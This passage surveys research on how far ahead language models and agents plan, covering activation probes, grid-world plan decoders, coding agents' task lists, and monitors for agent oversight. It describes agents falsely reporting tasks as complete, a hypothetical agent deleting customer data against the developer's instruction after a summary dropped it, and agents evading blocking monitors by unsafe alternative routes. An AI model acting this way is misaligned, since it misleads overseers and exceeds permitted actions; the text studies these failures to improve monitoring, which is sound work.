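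The same small model does appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. It wrote the list's name, then a comma, and eight tokens later the number 1, which tells Python to use the second item. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead and never specified how to sort the list, so its choice to write the comma apparently depended on the number it would write later.

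Of 60 examined tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved, 24 could be classified as planned or improvised. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, with no clear rule for when it did each. The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

In one task that the base model failed, it was planning towards two incompatible formulas. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for the minus sign in the wrong formula, the model wrote the correct one. They suggest that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form. This conclusion is tentative, since they used only 24 tasks, selected because the tuned model had solved them.

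Nainani and colleagues' method works only on finished text, because it needs the later words to search for their representations. A live monitor wouldn't have those words. The researchers propose looking for features that promote words absent from the input, but they haven't tested this.

### From one line to a whole task

The rhyme studies show that some language models can choose a word before writing it, and that this stored choice affects the words leading up to it. The choice is stored across only about eight tokens, whereas an agent may produce thousands of tokens on a task and read the results of many actions along the way. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B keep attending to the end of the first line throughout the second. In principle, a model could retrieve a much older plan in the same way, but couplets are too short to test whether any model does.

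Evidence of planning can be weaker when the plan is less constrained, as an experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe at the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with those from another story, the model wrote the other story's animal less than 10% of the time. This result is weak evidence against a plan, because the model could still read the rest of the original prompt. One model described "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many animals, so it had little need to decide on the fox in advance.

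Finding a rhyme plan also gives little help in finding other plans. The attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma-2-9B contribute little when the model answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen think models learn separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks. A couplet also has a known end point and a short list of suitable words, whereas an agent's next subgoal might take effect at any time, and nobody can list all the possible subgoals beforehand.

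Stronger agents may have long plans despite the weak results for Qwen3. Most of the open models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and planning generally increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to reward planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from the words it chose, so this training may reward agents more for looking ahead.

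In Qwen3-32B, a probe at the newline can help an overseer predict the rhyme, but editing the activations there would almost never change it. In a couplet, reading the plan also gives little extra warning, because the rhyme word appears a few tokens later. The warning would be much more useful if an agent stored a choice hundreds of steps before acting on it, but none of these experiments tested whether agents do this.

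## How far ahead reasoning language models represent answers and moves

A model that plans a rhyme has to store it for only about eight tokens. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought first, may write thousands of tokens before it answers or acts. If its activations contained the conclusion from the start, a monitor could read it long before it appeared in the text. Probes can detect the conclusion early to some extent for questions that the model could nearly answer from memory. When a task needs several dependent steps, probes usually can't find the outcome until the model has written most of those steps.

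### Reading the answer partway through the reasoning

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a probe called Tele-Lens and applied it to 12 tasks. In the parity task, the model receives a string of 5 to 100 digits and must determine whether a particular digit occurs an even or odd number of times. In the cycle task, it receives a shuffled list of links between points and must determine whether a path connects two of them. Other tasks include mathematics problems, logic puzzles and knowledge questions. Each task has a short list of possible answers, so the researchers could compare the probe with guessing.

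The researchers studied two models. The first, Qwen3-32B, is a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The second is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no built-in reasoning mode, that they trained with reinforcement learning to reason on these 12 tasks. The trained model's reasoning is about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's and much more direct. The researchers treat its horizon as an upper limit for these tasks, because a model with so much practice should have the best chance of planning ahead.

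Tele-Lens reads the activations $h$ of a single token at a single layer and computes

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GeLU}((h + e_\delta)A)\,B\,L\big)$$

The fitted matrix $A$ compresses the activations to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and the fitted matrix $B$ expands the result back to the activations' original size. $L$ is the model's own output matrix, which turns activations into a probability for every token. The researchers add a vector $e_\delta$ to specify how many tokens ahead to predict, and omit it when predicting the final answer.

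On the parity task, they checked the probe each time the model had just counted a digit. The table shows the probability it gave to the model's eventual answer, where guessing would give 50%:

| Digit the model has just counted | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 51% | 52% |
| Second from last | 51% | 51% |
| Last | 97% | 94% |

Parity can hide partial planning, because one uncounted digit may reverse the answer. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 18 of the 41 digits are the one to be counted, so a model that had internally counted all but one of the 41 digits could still predict the answer only slightly better than chance. But the probe did no better than chance even after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, when it needed to look only one digit ahead and had the whole string in its prompt.

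The probe could have missed an answer stored in some unusual form, but it was trained on tokens from throughout the reasoning and read the answer easily one digit later. The models' behaviour also fits the result. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 46.8% of parity problems and 45.4% of cycle problems right, which is no better than guessing. With reasoning, it got 80.9% and 96.6%. On the cycle task, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or a full cycle.

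On knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe did better than chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. This was true for both CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Qwen3-32B can answer 77.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions without any reasoning, so there is often an answer for the probe to detect early on.

Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a rough impression of the answer, because the probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered immediately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since an imperfect probe would be less accurate than the model even if the activations contained exactly the answer the model would have given.

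The early signal was still reliable enough to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. When the probe was very confident within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. Qwen3-32B then skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no parity problems. Its average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

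Tele-Lens also had little success predicting the reasoning that leads to the answer. For the trained 7B model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two positions, but accuracy generally fell as the distance grew to eight tokens. Accuracy held up at longer distances on the parity and cycle tasks, where the reasoning repeats a fixed format.

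The probe could predict the total length of the reasoning on parity, but it could have done so even if the model hadn't planned all of it. The model counts digit by digit, so a longer string produces longer reasoning, and the length of the string is visible in the prompt. On the cycle task, the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are, which the number of links in the prompt doesn't reveal. The probe's predictions on that task were poor.

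### Telling a decision from the next word

An answer probe that predicts accurately may be detecting the answer a model is about to mention rather than one it has chosen. A model that compares several candidate answers writes them out, and just before it writes each one, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether a model's final answer can be predicted early, using puzzles in which the model discusses wrong candidates before reaching the right one. At the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one, they trained one probe to predict the candidate it was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of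 the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from chance 16 tokens before the answer to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. In a more exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the activations before a mention of one candidate with those from before a mention of another. The model then mentioned the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer hardly ever changed.

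They also report a counterexample, in which Qwen3-8B's final answer to MMLU questions was much easier to read than the next option its reasoning would mention. The probe predicted the final answer well even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time, so it was picking up the model's own answer and not just information in the question.

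This fits the early signal that Xu and colleagues found on knowledge questions. We can't tell from it whether the task makes the difference, because Han and colleagues also changed the model, the type of probe and the tokens they examined. They tried a matched comparison, but several of their probes failed to train, and they rightly don't count those failures as evidence that the information was absent.

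On parity, the answer becomes readable just before the model states it, so the jump to 97% could reflect a finished calculation, the next word, or both. In each case, a monitor gets little warning before the answer appears.

### Decoding a grid-world agent's next ten moves

An agent's future moves are closer to a plan than the answer to a puzzle is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on navigating grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Before each move, the model receives a new prompt that shows the complete grid as text, including the walls, the goal and the agent's current position. The model reasons and then outputs one move: up, down, left or right.

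The researchers recorded activations just before the model started reasoning and again just before it output its move. They trained a small transformer, the plan decoder, on 3,000 walks to predict up to ten moves from either recording, and tested it on 300. The decoder predicts all the moves at once, so it can't produce a plausible route by extending its own earlier predictions. A five-move prediction counts as correct only if all five match the moves the agent then made.

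The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activations from after reasoning. The activations from after reasoning also gave better predictions of the first two, three and four moves together. From five moves on, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, with 7.3% of five-move, 5.0% of six-move and 3.8% of seven-move sequences correct.

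This reversal means that the later moves became harder to decode after reasoning. Before reasoning, the decoder's accuracy fell from 41.5% for one move to 7.3% for five, so when all the earlier moves were right, it got each further move right about 65% of the time on average. After reasoning, accuracy fell from 66.5% to below 7.3%, so that average was below 58%.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations represent from the overall layout towards the next action. In a second experiment that supports this, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations, square by square, and accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The goal's position was one of the details that became harder to decode.

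The researchers observed this shift only in the few tokens they recorded. The grid is still in the prompt after the model has reasoned, and the model can still attend to it. A monitor that reads only the last few tokens could therefore stop detecting the goal while the model still has access to it.

The decoder's 66.5% accuracy is also lower than one might expect, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning and gives it a probability close to 1. Either the decoder reads the activations poorly, or the choice is stored mainly in the written reasoning and the model retrieves it from there when it writes the move.

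### How much of the ten-move plan is real?

If a decoder guessed each of five moves at random from four directions, its chance of getting them all right would be

$$0.25^5 \approx 0.00098$$

or about 0.1%. The decoder's 7.3% is about 75 times as high, which looks like strong evidence of a plan. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because it treats each move as independent of the one before. Paths to a goal often run straight for several squares, so an agent that has just moved right will probably move right again.

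Suppose the agent repeats its previous move 65% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, though it seems plausible for open grids and long corridors. A decoder could then read only the first move, get it right 41.5% of the time, and predict the same direction five times. Its success rate would be

$$0.415 \times 0.65^4 \approx 0.074$$

or 7.4%, which is as good as the actual decoder, even though it found no information about any move after the first. Predicting all the moves at once doesn't prevent this shortcut, since every output can use the same information about the first move. A better baseline would repeat the most likely first move. Another would be a decoder trained on the text of the grid, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board.

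The researchers found that a four-layer decoder was not consistently better than a two-layer one, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the mazes itself. However, a rough idea that the goal is to the right would be enough to predict several moves without solving the maze.

There is also less evidence about long sequences than the phrase "ten-move plan" suggests, because the recorded sequences averaged only 4.9 moves. With 300 test walks, 7.3% is at most 22 correct predictions, so the reversal at the fifth move depends on few cases.

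The labels are also a problem because the agent chooses each move after the first in response to a new prompt, with a new round of reasoning. The decoder is therefore predicting what the model will do when it considers the grid again. It could succeed even if the model had never thought beyond the first move, because the same model tends to make similar choices on the same grid.

An intervention could help show whether the decoded information affects the agent's moves. Arghal and colleagues paired grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and so required different moves. When they copied activations from one grid's run into the other's in a single layer, the model's move changed in none of 456 runs, whether they replaced the activations for the grid itself or those at the points where they had trained the plan decoder.

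Replacing the activations in every layer changed the move only at the tokens that represent the grid or at the token just before the action. Doing this at the grid tokens is much like showing the model a different grid, and doing it just before the action is much like replacing the decision itself, so neither result identifies a stored route. The failure of single-layer replacements doesn't rule one out either, because the model may keep the same information in several layers and at several tokens, as Gemma-3-27B does with its rhymes.

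The agent's written reasoning was sometimes short-sighted too. In another version of the task, fog hid the parts of the grid the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B often walked back and forth or headed for known dead ends, and its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step. The researchers saw similar behaviour in GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. A monitor that read all of the reasoning in this task might still have found no long-term plan.

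### Measuring a horizon without training a probe to predict

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid trained predictors because a powerful probe may do some of the work itself. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

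Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, equally often. If they always match, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 75% of the time, it is about 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, it is 0.

This calculation is impractical for hundreds of thousands of activations, so the researchers first train a network to compress all the activations from the model's processing of the prompt into one of 256 codes. A similar network compresses the final-layer activations at each later token into one of 64 codes. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together. If the prompt's code shares a lot of information with the code for a token several places ahead, the model's early processing is relevant to that later choice.

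They applied this to small transformers they had trained from scratch, about the size of the smallest GPT-3. These models do not write any reasoning. In one task, the models continued sentences in an artificial language with its own grammar. The shared information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later.

In the other main task, the model had to find a path between two points in a network. On paths with two intermediate points, the prompt's code shared more information with the second point than with the first. On paths with four, the shared information didn't decline steadily from each point to the next. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may partly work backwards from the goal, as the Sokoban network does. How far ahead a model computes therefore seems to depend on what its task requires.

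They also tested whether the model represents routes it doesn't take. Each puzzle had two correct paths, plus decoys that started at the same point but never reached the goal. In puzzles the model solved, they measured how much information its encoding of the prompt shared with the unused correct path, and divided that by the amount it shared with a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the model represents the unused path more strongly than the decoy. For models trained with standard next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones.

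The prompt lists the links in all the paths, so a simple copy of it should not favour the correct ones. The model must have processed correct and incorrect paths differently. But it may only have marked which points connect to the goal, without comparing the two correct paths as alternative plans.

On short paths, the compression reduces about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, so it may discard the details that make up a plan. The researchers therefore compare results only within one task and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

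### Earlier claims that models plan whole responses

The short horizons on parity seem to conflict with the findings of Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose, whether its answer would be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts. All six predictions beat simple baselines, and many probes also worked on a second dataset for the same task.

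Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their whole response in advance. However, several of these properties depend heavily on the prompt. A hard mathematics problem needs more steps and is more likely to be answered wrongly, so a probe could predict the number of steps and whether the answer is correct from the problem's difficulty. Testing on a second dataset doesn't rule out this explanation, because difficulty has similar effects there. The multiple-choice questions were mostly about everyday knowledge, where Xu and colleagues also found an early signal.

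The story experiment is harder to explain this way, since the prompt doesn't determine the animal. But in a similar task, Hanna and Ameisen found that replacing the activations a probe could read rarely changed the animal. Dong and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model's activations contain a rough description of what it is likely to write, but much weaker evidence that this description guides the writing.

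When the researchers tracked the animal and the correctness of the answer through the response, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. They interpret this as the model first outlining the response, then working more locally. The rise at the end could partly come from the text, which narrows down the possible animals and answers as it grows.

Some early signals do affect behaviour. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning. Steering the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks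 for yes-or-no answers at the last token before the reasoning starts, and tries to change them by steering.

This is the strongest evidence that a model can form conclusions before it writes them. But deciding whether to call a tool is a single yes-or-no choice, and the request may make the answer obvious. It doesn't require the model to plan a sequence of tool calls or predict what each one will return.

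Not every simple choice forms early. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that reasons about whether to act or abstain. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a predictor that used only text. At the end they scored 0.976. By then the activations may include information copied from the written reasoning, so a high score at that point is weak evidence of what the model represented before it wrote.

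A short list of options is therefore not enough to make a model's choice readable in advance. Early signals of that choice seem most likely when the model can recognise the right option from the prompt, and least likely when each step of the work depends on the previous result.

### How many steps a model can plan without writing

Probes can only show what a particular method finds. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests what models can do when they can't write intermediate steps. Its puzzles have several branches of equal length that start at the same point. The model is given the links in the network and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point after the start on that branch. These first points all look alike, so the model has to trace the branch back from its end, one link at a time.

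A tiny transformer trained from scratch learned to solve branches of up to three steps. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, but it reached seven when shown examples. The standard is lenient, because a model counts as reaching a given length if it does detectably better than guessing. Models allowed to write out the steps solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

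Qwen3-32B can trace five links internally but doesn't look one digit ahead on the parity task, probably because the parity task let it write down its count. A model that can do this doesn't need to calculate the answer in advance, so its usual horizon can be much shorter than its maximum. If developers trained a model to reason in fewer words, it might do more of the work in its activations, where the text would no longer reveal it.

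The limit also depends on training. *The Depth Ceiling* gave models puzzles of only one length and rewarded only the final answer. It cites earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps internally because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. The limit of five to seven steps is therefore better evidence of what models tend to discover on their own than of what a transformer can do.

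### What a monitor could read before the text exists

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action after investigating a system and comparing several options to work out which would achieve its goal. At the start, its activations may contain the request and perhaps a rough leaning. If the task is like parity, they won't contain the action, so no monitor could find it there, because the model hasn't worked it out yet. A probe that finds no harmful plan before the reasoning starts therefore gives little assurance that the reasoning won't lead to one.

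A monitor that reads activations would have to keep checking as the model writes. On parity problems, it would detect the answer at about the point when a reader could work it out from the written count. It would therefore have little advantage over a monitor that reads the chain of thought, if the text accurately records the model's work. Activations could be more useful for choices that form early, such as whether to call a tool, because the monitor could give a warning before the model writes anything.

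It would help to know which kind of task the agent is doing. In the experiment where Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning, early readings were confident on some knowledge questions but never on parity, which suggests that confidence could help distinguish the two kinds of task. A monitor could treat an uncertain reading as a sign that the answer isn't settled yet and check again later. However, Tele-Lens works only on tasks with a short list of possible answers.

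All the models these researchers probed are much smaller than the frontier models of late 2026. The largest in the three main studies has 32 billion parameters, and the models Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained have at most about 0.3 billion. Larger models may well have longer horizons. Dong and colleagues found that their probes did better on larger models within a family, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models. But the gain from size in *The Depth Ceiling* was small, from three steps in a transformer with 1.6 million parameters to seven in GPT-5.4.

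Anyone with access to a frontier model's activations could easily repeat the parity experiment on it. If the answer became readable ten digits before the end of the count, a monitor would gain ten counting steps of warning. If it still became readable only at the last digit, that would suggest that even very capable models work out this kind of answer step by step in the text, rather than internally in advance.

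## Software agents that write their plans down, and the monitors that read them

The models in the parity experiments had to write down their count to get the answer right. Coding agents also depend on writing, from a task list that covers a whole afternoon to a command that runs in a second. An overseer can read all of this without a probe, but it's harder to tell which parts the agent will act on.

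### One task and five kinds of record

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and to fix the fault without editing the customer database. The task takes several hours and a few hundred actions.

The agent starts with a task list: find the payment code, write a test that reproduces the double charge, fix the code, run all the tests and report back. Before each action, it writes a chain of thought. For example, it might write that the retry function might send a payment again, so it should open the file containing that function. It then makes a tool call, which instructs another program to open the file.

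After two hours, the record of the work no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls, has the model write a summary and continue from it. The summary includes the new test and the suspicious retry function, but omits that the test never reproduced the fault and that the developer had said not to change the database. The agent then adds a step to its task list: delete the duplicate charges from the customer database.

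| Record | How far ahead it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | The whole task | Nearly every individual action |
| Chain of thought | Often the next action or the next few | Most of the later plan |
| Tool call | One action | The purpose of the action |
| Context summary | The remaining steps, with a short history | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Revised task list | The rest of the task | Why the plan changed |

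A monitor that compared the new list with the summary would find no conflict. To find one, it would have to compare the list with the developer's original request, which the agent may no longer have. The harness can prevent this loss by always keeping the request in the context.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A task's horizon is the number of steps it requires, a model's context length is how much text it can process at once, and a system's memory is the information that remains available later. An agent with a short context can complete a long task by summarising as it goes, but Chen and colleagues note that this puts correctness at some risk.

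### Do agents follow the plans they have?

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, with four models. The harness's instructions set out a standard plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. An agent might follow a plan it wrote itself more closely, because that plan would probably suit its habits.

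The researchers scored each run by

$$C = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur in the run. Order is the share of phases that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has coverage 0.5, order 0.5 and fidelity 1, so it scores 0.63. If it completes all four phases but writes its test before looking at the code, it scores 0.91.

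The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a specialised coding model, consistently followed the phases in order but also did a lot outside the plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but it often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

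To find out how much the plan influenced this behaviour, Liu and colleagues removed it from the instructions. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of it, presumably because they had learned a similar routine in training. The DeepSeek models mostly found the code, patched it and stopped. All four models fixed fewer bugs, though the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini.

A match between plan and behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the agent is following the plan, just as a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. In both cases the remedy is to intervene, which here means changing the plan and seeing what happens. When the researchers moved the reproduction test after the patch in the plan, Devstral-small kept writing the test first. When they deleted the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote such tests, but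 less consistently than with no plan. So the written plan had some influence, but the models' habits often outweighed it.

Departing from a plan can be sensible. In some runs under the standard plan, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test and then spent the rest of the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have memorized the solution during training. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that fixed the bug followed the plan more closely than failed runs did, but the other two models showed no clear difference. A monitor that raised an alarm at every departure would flag many good decisions.

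### What happens as tasks get longer

As an agent works, file contents and error messages accumulate after the plan at the top of its context. Liu and colleagues suspected that this weakens the plan's influence, so they repeated the plan every five steps. All four models then fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 clearly followed the plan more closely by their measure. The reminders may therefore have helped in ways the measure doesn't capture, such as by stopping the agent from exploring unrelated directories.

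On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, plan-following scores were 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort on repeated searching and patching, often without reaching validation. This comparison covers only 31 problems and doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, varied task length more directly. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions didn't count. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

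Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, and planning and memory failures became the most common kinds. The memory failures included forgetting a constraint, as in the shop example. In one planning failure, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished copying the data. A language model sorted the failures into categories. On 40 runs, its labels agreed with human labels at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.61. The general trend is therefore more reliable than the label on any single run.

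Agents would succeed less often on longer tasks even if they never forgot anything. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. So a lower success rate doesn't by itself show that the agent lost its plan, which is why the change in the kinds of failure matters.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *StateM*, tried to keep the agent from losing track of its plan by storing the plan outside the conversation. Their harness keeps a file that divides the task into phases, each with instructions and exit conditions. The agent receives the instructions when it enters a phase, and the harness checks the conditions before the agent moves on. With this system, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, compared with a reference score of 83.1%.

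That is a large gain, but the researchers changed several things at once and had developed the file's rules on this benchmark. On separate business tasks that they had held back during development, the average gain was about one percentage point. Qin and colleagues treat the idea that plans fade as a working hypothesis.

The phase file also helps an overseer, because it records the agent's current phase much as an options agent records its current option. The harness can check some exit conditions itself, such as whether a test passes. Others require judgement, and the file may contain only the agent's statement that it has met them. Qin and colleagues stress that such a statement isn't independent verification, and the same is true of a ticked item on an ordinary task list.

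### A full plan or one step at a time

An agent can plan all its tool calls at the start, or choose each one after seeing the result of the last. Many developers prefer the second method because the agent can react to surprises immediately. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on questions that require looking things up.

In one example, the agent must find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A full plan would list four steps: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent and compare the two companies. The harness runs these calls without prompting the model again unless one fails, in which case the model gets a record of everything that has happened so far and writes a new plan for the rest. The step-by-step agent would have the same information at that point, so the methods differ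 mainly in how often the model reconsiders what to do.

Across five sets of questions and four models, step-by-step planning had no consistent advantage in accuracy, while full plans used two to three times fewer tokens overall. These three results show how much the comparison varied:

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
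|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Gemini-3-Flash did badly when it planned one step at a time, partly because it got stuck. On HotpotQA, it repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of questions, compared with 5.9% when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that planning all the way to the goal pushes a model to change its approach, whereas a model that chooses only the next call may try the same call again.

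*M-Plan* (2026) also found that guidance at every step used many more tokens than occasional hints, without improving success. Its own method adds a memory of earlier work, so the frequency of planning may not explain the whole difference.

A full plan is useful to a monitor because it lists the exact tool calls before the first one runs. But a call can succeed and still return misleading information, which wouldn't trigger a new plan. Otani and colleagues' study also used well-defined questions and stable data sources. The agent in the shop example can't list its tool calls in advance because it doesn't yet know which file contains the fault. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful for exploratory work like this.

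### Monitors that read actions and their results

A long run produces far more text than a person can check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether a language model can pick out the decisions that a user should look at. It has three parts:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a task document, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the finished code that the document no longer specifies.
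- In SilentSwap, they make five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but still pass the existing tests.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real coding session up to the moment before the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision that caused the objection.

FeedbackTrace is the closest to ordinary oversight. Eight models read the raw session record and scored from 0.26 to 0.51 at identifying the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.42. Sun and colleagues then used a program to group each request with the actions and responses that followed it, sort these groups by subtask, and mark the current subtask. This raised the average to 0.47 and also helped most models find the evidence for their judgements.

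Even with this help, the best score was 0.52, from the open-weight model GLM-5.3, so the monitors often missed decisions that mattered to users. The benchmark may also be easier than real oversight because it takes its targets from users' objections, which leaves out decisions that no user noticed.

Other monitors block actions instead of reporting them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour. In one study of household agents, monitoring during the run reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another, on agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings those agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that most of the field's main findings rest on one or two studies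 in narrow domains.

They also conclude that the guarantees from such monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. A program could in principle check an entire written plan against a rule, such as "finish the copy before deleting the backup". But someone first has to translate the plan and the rule into a formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the check could approve a dangerous plan. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning.

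### False claims that the work is done

In the shop example, the agent's final report might say that it had reproduced the fault when its test had not. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect such reports from a model's activations. They gave agents some normal tasks and others that could not be completed as instructed, for example because a file was unreadable. They counted a run as unfaithful if the agent reported success anyway, and as faithful if it admitted failure or disclosed that it had used a substitute source.

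The researchers collected 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 940 of the runs were unfaithful. At each step, the probe combines the activations at the last input token with those from the first step and the two or three most recent steps. The first step is included because it should contain the user's original request. Leaving it out lowered the probe's F1 score by 6 to 11 percentage points.

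For comparison, two language models judged the same runs by reading the final report, the last 30% of the record or the whole record. The table shows how well each method separated unfaithful runs from faithful ones, measured by AUROC:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.934 |
| Best language-model judge | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.838 |

The judges did about as well with the last 30% of the record as with all of it. They were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current model might close the gap. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same kinds of task.

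Averaged over many runs, the probe's risk score was higher in unfaithful runs even before the agent wrote its report, and in Qwen3-8B it was high from the early steps. This could be an early sign of a false report, or, more simply, the probe could be detecting tasks that the agent can't complete as instructed. Every unfaithful run came from such a task, so detecting them would be enough to do better than chance. Comparing agents that admitted failure on these tasks with agents that didn't would help to separate the two explanations.

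Xu and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. When the risk score passed 0.5, the harness prompted the agent to check its claims against what it had done. With instructions that pressed the agent to finish, this cut Qwen3-8B's rate of unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 19.7%. Asking for honesty in the instructions instead cut it to 33.1%, and combining the two cut it to 9.8%. Some of the benefit may come from the checks themselves rather than from using the probe to time them.

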